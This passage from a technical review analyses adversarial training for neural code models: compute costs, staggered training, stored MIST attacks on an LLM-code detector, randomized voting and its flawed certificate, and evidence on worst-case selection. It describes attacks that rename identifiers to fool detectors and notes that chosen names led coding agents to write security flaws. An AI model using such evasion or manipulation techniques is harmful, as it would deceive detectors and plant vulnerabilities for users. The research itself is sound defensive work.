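Ramakrishnan and colleagues search again for every batch, but they prepare everything that doesn't depend on the weights beforehand. Their transformations work on the syntax tree, whereas the network reads tokens or paths through the tree. Running the full search inside the training loop would mean calling an external program-analysis tool at every step and converting its output for the network. They therefore run the tool once and store $S_x$, the set of all program sketches that the adversary may need for the program $x$. With $k=1$ there are up to eight per program, or 1.2 million for a training set of 150,000 functions. During training, the loop only has to fill the holes:

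$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z\in S_x,\;r\in R}L(\theta,z[r],y)\Big]$$

Here $R$ contains the possible words, and $z[r]$ is the sketch $z$ with the word $r$ in its hole. The printed formula takes the maximum over both the sketches and the words. Averaging over the sketches instead would train the model differently. If one filled sketch has a loss of 0.9, another 0.7 and the other six 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 and the whole gradient comes from the worst program. With an average, the loss would be 0.425 and the worst program's gradient would have a weight of only one eighth.

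The stored sketches don't depend on the model's weights, so they don't need to be recomputed during training. The best words do depend on the weights, so the search chooses them again for each batch. Storing the sketches also fixes the sites, for example which local variable the adversary may rename. Each function then has a fixed, finite perturbation set, so Danskin's theorem applies. The remaining inexactness comes from using a gradient estimate to choose the words.

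### What an epoch costs

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary weight update costs about as much as three forward passes. Suppose the search considers $m$ sketches, of which $h$ have holes. It takes $s$ gradient steps to fill each hole and then computes the true loss of every filled program. Training finally updates the weights on both the worst program and the original. Compared with ordinary training, one epoch costs

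$$C = 2 + hs + \frac{m}{3}$$

Each gradient step takes as much compute as an ordinary weight update, and each loss evaluation takes a third as much. With eight sketches, seven holes and one gradient step per hole, an epoch takes $2+7+8/3\approx 11.7$ times as much compute as usual, where the 2 counts the two weight updates. With ten gradient steps per hole, it takes about 75 times as much. Skipping the weight gradients during the search can lower the 11.7 to about 9.3.

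The same accounting gives rough costs for other searches. For PGD, the table assumes training on the attacked images alone.

| Search for each training example | Cost of one epoch, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| SPACE with three passes, which also supply the weight gradients | 3 |
| Seven-step PGD on images | 8 |
| One edit ($k=1$), gradient-based choice of words | 11.7 |
| MHM renaming, with 1,614 queries | About 540 |
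| One edit, trying all 105,001 programs | About 35,000 |
| All 32,768 sequences of five edits, gradient-based choice of words | About 43,700 |

These figures count only the network's passes, not the time spent parsing and rewriting programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train against single edits because of the number of passes required. They found that this training also gave some protection against sequences of five edits.

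Measured training times vary just as widely. Han and colleagues timed two defences for CodeBERT on defect detection. SPACE took 2,240 seconds (37 minutes) of additional training, while RoPGen, which trains on rewritten programs, took 141,010 seconds (39 hours).

### Attacking the model once per epoch

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) combines adversarial training with contrastive pre-training, which needs no labels. Contrastive pre-training teaches a network to represent a program and its behaviour-preserving variants by similar vectors, and different programs by different vectors. The paper's version, CLAW, uses a random variant and an adversarial one. The adversarial variant comes from a gradient-based search for the words that move the program's vector furthest from the original's.

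This pre-training helped when the researchers kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained only the rest of the model. On Python summarization, the F1 score under attack was 19.05, compared with 15.47 for ContraCode, an earlier method that uses only random variants. After adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights, however, the scores were 32.65 and 32.39. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had overwritten what the pre-training had taught, and proposed to attack the model less often:

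```
for each epoch e:
    for each batch B:
        update θ on B
    if e is a multiple of τ:
        for each batch B:
            B' = attacked versions of B, found with the current θ
            update θ on B'
```

They call this staggered adversarial training. Staggering changes how often the attacks happen, but in the printed algorithm the model still trains on each attacked batch immediately after the search finds it. Attacking the whole training set at the start of an epoch and then training on the stored results would instead use programs that were up to an epoch old.

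At $\tau=1$, the search still attacks every batch once per epoch, so only larger values of $\tau$ save compute. With the eight-sketch search above, an average epoch at $\tau=5$ would take about 3.1 times as much compute as an epoch of ordinary training, and one at $\tau=10$ about 2.1 times as much. But Jia and colleagues found the best balance of accuracy and robustness at $\tau=1$.

The table gives their main results on Python summarization. Robust F1 is the score when a gradient-based attack may change one site.

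| Training | Clean F1 | Robust F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary | 33.33 | 26.16 |
| Supervised, adversarial for every batch | 33.03 | 32.20 |
| CLAW pre-training, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.57 | 29.97 |
| CLAW pre-training, adversarial fine-tuning for every batch | 32.97 | 32.65 |
| CLAW pre-training, staggered fine-tuning (CLAWSAT) | 42.12 | 40.70 |

The staggered method does much better on both scores, mostly because of the fine-tuning. With ContraCode's pre-training instead of CLAW's, staggered fine-tuning still reached 41.01 and 39.80.

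It is less clear that the schedule itself is responsible, because the staggered method also trains on the clean programs. The per-batch baseline follows Mądry and colleagues, who train only on attacked inputs. At $\tau=1$, the staggered method therefore differs from this baseline in three ways: it separates the attacks from the clean updates, adds the clean programs, and makes twice as many weight updates in the same ten epochs. Preserving the pre-trained robustness doesn't explain why the clean score rose 5.55 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean programs for twenty epochs would show how much the additional updates contribute. Alternating between clean and attacked updates within each batch would isolate the schedule's effect.

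There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the schedule matters so much, which is an original derivation. When the learning rate is small, the order of the updates has little effect. Over $\tau$ epochs, the staggered method makes $\tau$ passes over the clean programs and one over the attacked ones, so it approximately minimizes

$$\text{ordinary loss}+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{robust loss}$$

At $\tau=1$ the two losses have equal weight, which is close to the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used within each batch. Danskin's theorem can justify the attacked updates in both methods if the search finds the maximizer.

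Jia and colleagues offer some evidence for their explanation. Fine-tuning moved the pre-trained weights a distance of 323 with per-batch attacks, 233 with the staggered method and 208 with ordinary training. The staggered method kept the weights closer to their pre-trained values than per-batch attacks did, even though it made more updates. Including clean programs in every batch might have had the same effect.

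The large gain also occurs in only one setting. The next table shows how much better the staggered method did than per-batch adversarial fine-tuning, with CLAW pre-training in both cases.

| Task and network | Gain in clean F1 | Gain in robust F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Python summarization, LSTM | 9.15 | 8.05 |
| Python summarization, transformer | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| Java summarization, LSTM | 2.91 | 2.70 |
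| Python completion, LSTM | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| Java clone detection, LSTM | 0.33 | 0.25 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time. Current code models are transformers, which gained about a quarter as much on Python summarization.

### Attacks stored before fine-tuning

*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one stored set of attacks for the whole of fine-tuning. The method starts from CodeGPTSensor, a detector that classifies functions as written by ChatGPT or by a person. Small edits easily cause it to misclassify code. It classified one Java function as machine-written with 99.99% confidence, but after the loop variable `j` was renamed `n`, it classified the function as human-written with 99.95% confidence.

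Their attack, MIST, is a genetic search. It keeps 30 edited versions of a program and repeatedly combines their renamings. It then changes each version again by either renaming an identifier or rewriting a structure, such as a `for` loop as a `while` loop, with equal probability. The new names come from CodeT5, a small code model. MIST selects versions by three criteria: a low probability for the right answer, new names close in meaning to the old ones, and few changed characters.

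The researchers first train the detector fully, then attack it on 10% of the training programs. For each program, they store the first version that fools the detector. If none does, they store the version for which the detector gives the right answer the lowest probability. They then fine-tune the detector for one epoch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% attacked programs.

| Test programs | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
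|---|---|---|
| Java, unedited | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Java, edited by MIST | 0.325 | 0.944 |
| Python, unedited | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Python, edited by MIST | 0.260 | 0.969 |

Retraining taught the detector to handle edits of this kind without reducing its accuracy on unedited code. But Danskin's theorem doesn't explain the improvement. The stored programs need not have the highest loss even for the original detector, because MIST also limits the size of the edits and the researchers keep the first edited program that fools the detector. Fine-tuning then changes the detector, but the stored programs aren't updated to match.

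The test programs have the same limitation. Both detectors were tested on the same edited programs, and the low scores before retraining suggest that MIST had edited them to fool the original detector. In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues tested retrained detectors only on programs that had fooled the original. High accuracy on such programs shows that the old attacks no longer work, but not how often an attacker would succeed by running MIST again on the new detector. That may succeed often, as a new search did against Ebrahimi and colleagues' adversarially trained news classifier.

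The further experiment also compared stored attacks from different searches. Detectors usually did best on the kind of attack they had trained on. Those trained on ALERT's renamings did worse on MIST's programs. Detectors trained on MIST's programs transferred better to other attacks, reaching an accuracy of 0.961 on Python programs from MOAA, another genetic renaming attack.

When MIST edits a function written by a person, CodeT5 chooses some of the names, but the label remains "human-written". Whether that label is still accurate is a question peculiar to this task, because the edit preserves the function's behaviour but a person no longer wrote all of it.

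Finding attacks to store can also take a lot of computation. For a function with six variables, MIST may run 30 rounds and query the model on about 930 programs. On the Java test set, it fooled CodeGPTSensor in 53.8% of cases, after 59 queries on average. If the same rates held for the training programs and every failed attack used about 930 queries, the mean would be about 460. Attacking 10% of the training set would then take as much computation as 15 epochs of ordinary training, which is more than one epoch of the per-batch search with eight sketches. Du and colleagues found that the attack with the highest success rate usually needs the most queries, so stronger stored attacks tend to take more computation. Storing attacks saves computation mainly because the search doesn't have to run again.

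### Training large models on generated variants

For large code models, some recent work skips the search and trains on variants that do not depend on the model's weaknesses. One example is the fine-tuning on perturbed prompts that Liu and colleagues describe as "aligned with adversarial training principles". *SemRep* (2026) trains code-editing models on semantics-preserving transformations. A model trained this way may learn to recognize transformed code as equivalent to the original, or to rewrite it in a standard form before editing it. Because these variants don't depend on the model's weights, they don't become outdated as the weights change, but they also don't follow the model's changing weaknesses.

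Han and colleagues go further and avoid training altogether. They call adversarial training "impractical" for large models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, both from 2023, because it requires heavy computation and access to the weights. But whoever trains a model has its weights, and the weights of these two are public. The amount of computation depends on the method. *MixAT*, for instance, applied embedding perturbation to Zephyr-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The objections apply most to searches that need hundreds of queries per program and to users who can reach a model only through an interface.

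### ENBECOME: voting instead of training

Han and colleagues' alternative, ENBECOME, leaves the model unchanged and alters its input. It makes 100 copies of each input program, picks 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in their names. For example, `env` might become `enQv` everywhere it occurs in a copy. The model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME returns the most frequent answer. The idea is that an adversarial name works only if it is exactly right, so random changes will usually stop it from fooling the model.

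On defect detection with CodeBERT, the vote lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%, while SPACE lowered it to 27.29% and RoPGen to 21.77%. The abstract reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy, but the results table shows a rise of 0.29 points, from 61.86% to 62.15%. The paper describes no attack tailored to the vote, such as a search for names that still mislead the model after random changes.

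The results for larger models are less informative. The vote reduced the ALERT attack's success rate from 86.54% to 30.04% for StarCoder and from 68.74% to 28.65% for CodeLlama, but the two models classified only 50.14% and 48.16% of unedited functions correctly. Guessing between the two possible answers would do about as well, so the models had little real ability for an attack to destroy.

ENBECOME also shifts computation from training to use. Creating the copies for 1,000 test programs took 1,328 seconds, and each prediction took another 0.724 seconds, so every program needs about two seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for a model trained with SPACE. ENBECOME's extra time per program adds up to SPACE's training time after about 1,100 programs, and to RoPGen's after about 69,000.

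### What the certificate covers

Besides voting, ENBECOME reports a certified radius, which is a number of identifiers that an attacker can rename without changing the vote. A valid certificate covers every renaming within the radius, including those never tried in a search.

The argument is easiest to follow if each copy shows $k$ of the program's $h$ identifiers and hides the rest behind a mask. If the attacker renames $r$ identifiers, the probability that a copy shows at least one of them is

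$$\beta = 1-\binom{h-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}$$

In all other copies the mask hides every renamed identifier, so the original and attacked programs look identical to the model and get the same answer. If the model answers correctly on a share $p$ of the original's copies, it answers correctly on at least $p-\beta$ of the attacked program's copies. The vote stays correct as long as $p-\beta$ exceeds one half. If a program has ten identifiers and each copy leaves one visible, renaming $r$ of them gives $\beta=r/10$. With $p=0.95$, renaming four identifiers leaves at least 0.55, but renaming five guarantees only 0.45, so the certified radius is 4.

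In practice $p$ is unknown, so ENBECOME estimates bounds on it from the 100 votes, using a 0.1% error level. Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for defect detection, where functions average 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they average 8.20.

One of the two problems with the proof is that it multiplies $\beta$ by an upper bound on $p$ before subtracting it. This is valid only if seeing one of those identifiers in the original program doesn't make a correct answer more likely, and informative names often do make it more likely. Subtracting $\beta$ itself would fix this but shorten some radii slightly.

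The more serious problem is that the proof assumes identifiers are masked, but the researchers tested a method that edits their characters. If an attacker renames `env` to `CPUArchState`, changing a character in each still leaves two different names. The copies of the original and attacked programs are then not identical, so the proof's central step fails. The proof can certify a vote over masked programs, but it does not establish the radii reported for the vote over programs with edited names.

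Even a correct certificate of this kind would apply only to renaming, and to the vote rather than the underlying model. It would not cover inserting dead code or renaming every variable in a typical function, since the average radius covers fewer than two of the function's six or seven identifiers.

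## Whether worst-case selection is what makes the training work

Danskin's theorem concerns the program with the highest loss. If the theorem explains why adversarial training works on code, training on the edits that raise the loss most should clearly work better than training on random edits of the same kind. If random edits work nearly as well, most of the benefit must come from something other than worst-case selection, because a random edit is rarely the worst one.

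### How much of the gain needs the gradient search

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained the same models in four ways, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The table gives F1 scores for their sequence model, an LSTM that predicts the names of Java methods in the CodeSearchNet collection.

| Training | Unedited code | One edit, random words | One edit, gradient-chosen words | Five edits, gradient-chosen words |
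|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Augmentation with random edits | 32.6 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| Worst transformation, random words | 38.1 | 34.0 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| Worst transformation, gradient-chosen words | 37.8 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

Under the one-edit gradient attack, the full method scores 15.6 points higher than ordinary training. Training with random words in the holes gives 12.9 of these points, so the gradient search adds only 2.7 points, or 17% of the gain. When the attacker picks words at random, using the search in training makes almost no difference (34.3 against 34.0).

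The random-word method still involves some selection, because it trains on the transformation with the highest loss. It scores 8.7 points more than augmentation, but that difference has several possible causes. Augmentation weights the original and edited programs equally, while the other two methods weight them 0.4 and 0.6. Augmentation also seems to pair each program with a single edited version, while the other methods draw on up to eight. The random-word method also scores 5.5 points more than augmentation on unedited code, which picking a more harmful transformation doesn't obviously explain.

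A higher score on unedited code also raises the score under attack. One way to correct for this is to compare the points lost to the attack, which were 15.1 after ordinary training, 8.0 after training with random words and 5.0 after training with gradient-chosen words. By this measure, the gradient search accounts for 3.0 of the 10.1-point improvement, or 30%.

The share varies a lot between datasets and models. The next table shows the full method's gain under the one-edit gradient attack and how much of that gain disappears when training uses random words.

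| Dataset | Sequence model: gain | Share from gradient | code2seq: gain | Share from gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| java-small | 8.7 | 52% | 7.0 | 50% |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 15.6 | 17% | 7.9 | 51% |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 16.0 | 15% | 2.8 | 46% |
| Py150 (Python) | 15.1 | 25% | 5.8 | 50% |

In absolute terms, the gradient search adds between 1.3 and 4.5 points in every case. The rest of the method adds much more for the sequence model than for code2seq, which explains most of the variation in the shares. Plain augmentation had almost no effect on code2seq, with changes between −1.2 and +0.7 points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq is harder to protect because its input is a sample of paths through the program's syntax tree, and one edit can alter several of them.

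The search in these experiments was much coarser than the algorithm's, so the results may understate what worst-case selection can do. The algorithm looks for new words for every batch, but in the experiments the gradient attack ran only once per epoch for the sequence model and once every two epochs for code2seq, so most updates used words chosen for older weights. Training also applied one transformation to each whole batch, the one with the highest loss over the batch. Suppose a batch has two functions, with losses of 3 and 1 under renaming and 1 and 3 under dead code. The average robust loss is 3, but applying either transformation to the whole batch gives an average of 2. Danskin's theorem can apply to this batch-level maximum, which is never higher than the average robust loss and may be well below it.

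### From one edit to five, and to unfamiliar edits

The model trained on single edits was also more robust to five edits, with an F1 of 29.7 under the five-edit attack, compared with 9.8 after ordinary training. Five edits lowered F1 by about one and a half times as many points as one edit did, both for the ordinary model (22.5 against 15.1) and for the adversarially trained one (8.1 against 5.0). One would expect this if the model learns to discount each inserted or changed word and the effects of several edits roughly add up. It need not happen in general, since two edits that are harmless alone can do damage together.

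The five-edit attack recombined the same eight transformations used in training. Results are much worse when the test edits differ in kind from the training edits. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six vulnerability detectors with eleven transformations on two datasets. They applied one transformation to the training programs and then either the same one or a different one to the test programs. With the same transformation, training restored 69.0% and 66.2% of the performance that the edits had cost. With a different one, the loss grew by 30.2% and 77.5%. For example, if an edit lowered a detector's accuracy from 65% to 60%, training on the same edit would bring it back to about 63.5%, while training on a different edit would leave it at about 58.5% or lower.

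Risse and Böhme used plain augmentation with one transformation at a time, so their study doesn't show whether a worst-case search over several transformations would transfer better. But their result is consistent with the limited scope of the robust loss.

They also built a dataset of 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and the other half their repaired versions. On average, detectors with ordinary training did worse than guessing on it. A useful detector has to ignore edits that leave the flaw in place and react to edits that remove it. Adversarial training on semantics-preserving edits rewards only the first ability.

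### Why type inference gained much less

Bielik and Vechev found that adversarial training alone did little to make their type-inference models more robust. They count a prediction as robust if the model survives every edit the attack tries. The table gives percentages of predictions for five kinds of network, two that read sequences (LSTM and DeepTyper) and three that read graphs.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, adversarial |
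|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 87.5 | 44.9 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| GCN | 82.6 | 81.9 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| GNT | 89.3 | 88.3 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| GGNN | 86.7 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 |

The gains range from 0.2 to 7.0 points, and the smaller ones are within the variation between training runs. Bielik and Vechev attribute the limited gains to the length of the input. Their models read whole files, often hundreds of lines long, and an edit anywhere can affect every prediction.

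Their remedy adds two components. The first lets the model abstain, by adding "abstain" to the possible answers and changing the loss to

$$-\ln(o\,p_y+p_{\text{abstain}})$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the right answer and $o$ is a bonus for giving it. If $o=1$, $p_y=0.2$ and $p_{\text{abstain}}=0.7$, the loss is only 0.11, compared with 1.61 for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and can't abstain. A model that always abstained would bring this loss to zero, so training starts with a large bonus and lowers it gradually.

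The other component is graph pruning, which can make exhaustive checks feasible. The method first uses the gradient of the loss to find the nodes that matter for a prediction. An optimizer then finds the smallest set of edge types that still connects those nodes to the node whose type the model has to predict. Whether an edge stays depends on the kinds of nodes it joins, not on their names, so renaming a variable can't change the pruning.

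Training then produces a series of models, each of which writes its predicted types into the program for later models to use. With the accuracy target set to 100%, seven GNT models together answered about 30% of the questions and abstained on the rest. They were robust in 99.98% of cases, counting abstentions as robust. A final model answers the remaining questions, so the complete system never abstains. For GGNN, the complete system reached 67.0% robustness and 87.7% accuracy, both higher than with ordinary or adversarial training alone. Every stage includes adversarial training, and the results don't separate the contributions of abstention, pruning and the series of models.

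Several differences could explain why Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw larger gains, and no experiment has varied them one at a time:

- **The network.** The gap is widest for Ramakrishnan and colleagues' sequence model. code2seq gained 2.8 to 7.9 points, close to the range that Bielik and Vechev report, although the two studies measure different things. An LSTM gained the most in both.
- **The score on unedited code.** Adversarial training raised it by 5.5 points on CodeSearchNet Java, which is about a third of the gain under attack. In Bielik and Vechev's experiments, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points.
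- **The amount of data.** Bielik and Vechev trained on 1,000 programs, which contain about 140,000 types to predict. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on 150,000 methods, and so on a far greater variety of code.
- **The test.** Bielik and Vechev's attack tries 1,300 sets of edits per prediction, while the one-edit attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues compares at most eight edited programs.

The number of attempts can hide a real improvement. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1% chance of fooling a model, and training lowers this to 0.2%. The chance of surviving eight attempts rises from 92% to 98%, but the chance of surviving 1,300 rises only from almost zero to 7%. A large number of attempts can also make an improvement more visible. If training lowers the chance of being fooled on each attempt from 0.1% to 0.02%, the chance of surviving 1,300 attempts rises from 27% to 77%.

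Bielik and Vechev's small random search during training is another possible explanation. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues got most of their gain from random words on three of the four datasets, so a lack of gradients is unlikely to be the full explanation.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

Adversarial training changes several things at once, and each could make a model more robust.

| Explanation | Prediction |
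|---|---|
| Training lowers the robust loss by descending on the worst case | A better search in training gives more robustness, including against new and stronger attacks |
| The model learns to ignore names and inserted text | Random words work nearly as well as chosen ones, the benefit doesn't extend to unfamiliar structural edits, and accuracy falls where names are informative |
| Training concentrates on hard examples | High-loss programs help even if they are not the worst versions of their originals |
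| Training acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting accidental patterns | Other forms of regularization help too, without any edited programs |
| The model sees more data | Any edited programs help, including easy ones |

These explanations can all be partly true. Learning to ignore names, for instance, is one way of lowering the robust loss.

This original derivation uses a hypothetical classifier to show how random renaming can achieve as much as worst-case renaming. The classifier chooses between two answers using two independent clues. The program's structure points to the right answer 80% of the time, and a variable's name does so 90% of the time. The best way to combine the clues is to add their log-odds, which are $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ for the structure and $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ for the name. The name always outweighs the structure, so an adversary who can choose the name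 can make every prediction wrong.

If the model is now trained on a mixture of 40% original and 60% randomly renamed programs, the name points to the right answer in $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.5=66\%$ of cases, so its weight falls to $\ln(0.66/0.34)=0.66$. With worst-case renaming, the name would point to the right answer in only 36% of cases, so the best weight is zero. In both cases the model's prediction now follows the program's structure, and accuracy under the worst renaming rises from 0% to 80%. The worst-case search removes the remaining reliance on names but does not further improve accuracy under attack.

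In the example, accuracy on unedited programs also falls from 90% to 80%, but the sequence model's score on unedited code rose. Learning to ignore names therefore can't be the only effect of the training, though it may well explain why random words helped so much.

### Testing high-loss programs against random and easy ones

*GenCode* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing selection on its own. At the start of each epoch, the method applies 18 code transformations and five text edits, such as deleting or swapping words, to the training programs. It computes the loss on every result and trains on the highest-loss ones, keeping as many as there were original programs. For comparison, the researchers also trained on the same number of randomly selected results and on those with the lowest losses.

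The table gives the success rate of the ALERT renaming attack on Java250, where the model classifies programs by the programming problem they solve. Text edits can break a program, but the problem it was meant to solve usually stays recognizable, so the label remains reasonable.

| Training programs | CodeBERT (%) | GraphCodeBERT (%) | CodeT5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 53.37 | 42.66 | 49.82 |
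| Lowest loss | 53.86 | 46.67 | 49.27 |
| Random | 44.87 | 38.86 | 42.34 |
| Highest loss | 40.65 | 33.81 | 39.76 |

Training on low-loss edited programs gave almost no protection, which is evidence against the idea that adding any edited programs would work. But low loss may not be the only reason. The method ranks all the candidates together, so selecting the lowest losses may fill the training set with many versions of the same easy programs.

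Random selection provided 67%, 43% and 74% of the improvement for the three models. It provided about two thirds on average across both renaming attacks (ALERT and MHM) and the two larger datasets. This average excludes the two smaller datasets because the paper's results for them differ between tables. Two thirds is less than the 83% that random words achieved for the sequence model on CodeSearchNet Java, but more than their share for code2seq. Random perturbations also accounted for much of the benefit in the SPACE experiments on embeddings.

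Selecting the $K$ highest losses from the whole pool differs from finding the worst version of each program, because the selection may include many versions of a difficult program and none of an easy one. Danskin's theorem still applies to this selection, though the derivation here is original. The sum of the $K$ highest losses is the maximum over all ways of choosing $K$ candidates, and a fixed pool has finitely many. If ties don't affect the selection, the gradient of the selected programs' total loss is therefore the gradient of this maximum, but only at the weights used to rank them. The method keeps the same selection for the whole epoch, so once the weights change, the selected programs may no longer have the highest losses.

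The experiment fits the hard-examples explanation at least as well. In a preliminary test, Dong and colleagues trained CodeBERT on 100 random groups of edited programs. Training on groups with higher average loss led to higher accuracy on unedited programs, and the correlation was strongest early in training. They also tried BADGE, an existing method that selects examples for both uncertainty and variety. On randomly transformed test programs, accuracy with BADGE was within 0.3 points of accuracy with highest-loss selection in all twenty comparisons.

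It is sometimes better to start training on easier examples than on hard ones. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) reports that CodeBERT did worse as programs went through more transformations, even though it had trained on all the variants. The paper therefore proposes training on the original programs first and on the transformed ones later, from easy to hard.

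Random selection might also do better if both methods used the same amount of computation. Scoring 23 candidates per program takes 23 forward passes, about as much computation as 7.7 weight updates. Random selection skips this scoring, so with the same total computation it could train on more than eight times as many programs. Dong and colleagues instead gave both methods the same number of training programs.

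The regularization explanation has some support from an experiment on text, in which changing a film-review classifier's loss improved robustness more than the inner search did. Raina and colleagues divided the classifier's scores by 200 during training, before converting them into probabilities, so the classifier had to push the scores of right and wrong answers much further apart to get a low loss. This training used no attacks, yet it raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 18.8% to 26.8%, after a correction for overconfidence. PGD training on embeddings reached 17.7% without the division and 24.6% with it.

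### Models that defeat the search

Overconfidence alone can make a model look robust, as it did with DDi. Raina and colleagues showed this by multiplying the ordinary film-review classifier's scores by a large constant, without retraining it. This changed none of its answers, so every text that fooled the original classifier would still have fooled the scaled one, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

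For example, suppose the right answer's score is 4 points above the wrong one's, and a promising edit lowers the lead to 3. The wrong answer's probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, so a search based on these probabilities keeps the edit. If the scores are 20 times larger, the same edit lowers the lead from 80 to 60, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the right answer's probability to 1 in both cases, so the search can't distinguish the edit from a useless one.

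The opposite also works to some extent. Making the classifier extremely unsure raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%.

The rescaling that exposed the DDi model also undoes these effects. Choosing the scale that gives realistic probabilities on ordinary data was enough for the overconfident models, but the unsure model required the scale that made the attack most successful. Reusing texts that fooled the ordinary classifier was less effective against the DDi model than attacking it after rescaling. An evaluation therefore needs an attack that adapts to the model being tested.

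This problem could affect the results of Dong and colleagues, because the MHM and ALERT attacks are both guided by changes in the model's probabilities. On Java250, training on high-loss programs raised CodeBERT's mean confidence in correct answers from 95.5% to 97.1%, which they cite as a reason their models are harder to attack. But confidence alone doesn't explain the gain. MixCode, which trains on blends of pairs of programs, produced nearly the same confidence (96.9%), yet ALERT succeeded in 50.67% of cases against it, compared with 40.65% against highest-loss training. Rerunning the attacks on rescaled models would show whether the problem affects these results.

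Overconfidence is less of a threat to the measurements of Ramakrishnan and colleagues because their attack ranks words by the gradient, and multiplying every entry of a gradient by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Gradient-chosen words also lowered the adversarially trained model's F1 to 32.8, compared with 34.3 for random words, so training did not make the gradients useless to an attacker. It may still have made them less informative, which would make the model look more robust than it is. Computing the true loss for many words in each hole would test this.

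*Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection* (2022) gives another example of a fresh search defeating a model that had trained on stored attacks. The researchers fine-tuned XDA, a network that locates functions in compiled programs, on programs containing byte patterns that had fooled it. They then searched for new patterns and degraded its performance again without much effort. Patterns of other lengths, three and eight bytes, lowered its F1 to about 0.43. The fine-tuning also lowered its F1 on a set of ordinary programs from 0.924 to 0.810. The result is little evidence about a method that repeats the search as the weights change.

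### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Training can minimize the robust loss exactly and still produce a less robust model than standard training would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions.

In their setting, the first input number is $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and all the remaining numbers are noise. The adversary may shift the first number by a limited amount that never changes its sign, so the right answer stays recoverable. If $\epsilon$ is the limit during training, the error rate under attack is

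$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon}{\varphi}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number $\varphi$ depends on the noise, the size of the training set and the strength of the attack at test time, but not on $\epsilon$. The error therefore grows with every increase in $\epsilon$.

With 1,000 input numbers, 50 training examples, $r=12$ and a test-time attack that shifts the first number by up to 4.5, $\varphi$ is around 3. Ordinary training gives an error rate under attack of about 2%, and adversarial training with the same limit as the attack gives about 31%. Adversarial training does worse because it moves every training example toward the boundary, so the first number looks like ±1.5 instead of ±6. With only 50 examples, the other 999 numbers, which are noise, can separate the classes by chance, and the classifier comes to rely on them more.

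Optimization doesn't explain the poor results on new data, because the inner search is trivial, the loss is convex in the weights, and training reaches the lowest robust loss on its 50 examples. Danskin's theorem concerns only the loss on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee good results on new data.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks that tell water birds from land birds. Their attacks blurred the bird or changed its brightness. With 20 training images, adversarial training raised the error rate under attack. It made the networks slightly less likely to change their answers, but it increased their errors on unedited images by more. With more images, adversarial training helped, and 50 were enough for the blur attack. With few images, weaker attacks during training gave better results than stronger ones.

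The harm was specific to what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the right answer without changing it. Under ordinary pixel attacks with a small limit, adversarial training helped even with few training images. Replacing an informative variable name resembles a directed attack, because the name is evidence about the answer. Inserting dead code only adds a distraction. Adversarial training on code would therefore probably do harm mainly when the adversary can rename many variables and labelled programs are scarce, but this is a conjecture that the image experiments don't test. Bielik and Vechev's small training set could be a reason for their modest gains, but adversarial training did not make any of their five networks less robust on average.

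### Evidence from current code models

There is still little direct evidence comparing random and highest-loss selection in larger models. Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, two open code models with seven billion parameters each, both old by late 2026. On unedited Java250 programs, StarCoder2's accuracy was 97.83% with ordinary training, 99.23% with random selection and 99.41% with highest-loss selection, so random selection alone gave 1.40 points of the 1.58-point gain. The researchers did not run MHM or ALERT on these models. On programs with one random transformation, highest-loss selection raised the two models' accuracy by an average of 0.98 and 0.84 points across four tasks, but the researchers report no comparable figure for random selection.

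Small gains on random transformations do not show how much worst-case training could achieve, because chosen edits remain far more harmful than random ones. In Chang and colleagues' tests, chosen names led the coding agent Aider to write the targeted security flaw in 56.0% of cases, compared with 20.0% for random names and 8.0% for neutral ones. Random names were sometimes very harmful too, leading Claude Code to write weak cryptography in 60.0% of cases. The study trained no models, so it did not compare training on random names with training on chosen ones. That comparison would require fine-tuning one copy of the underlying model on each, with equal computation, and then repeating the search for harmful names.
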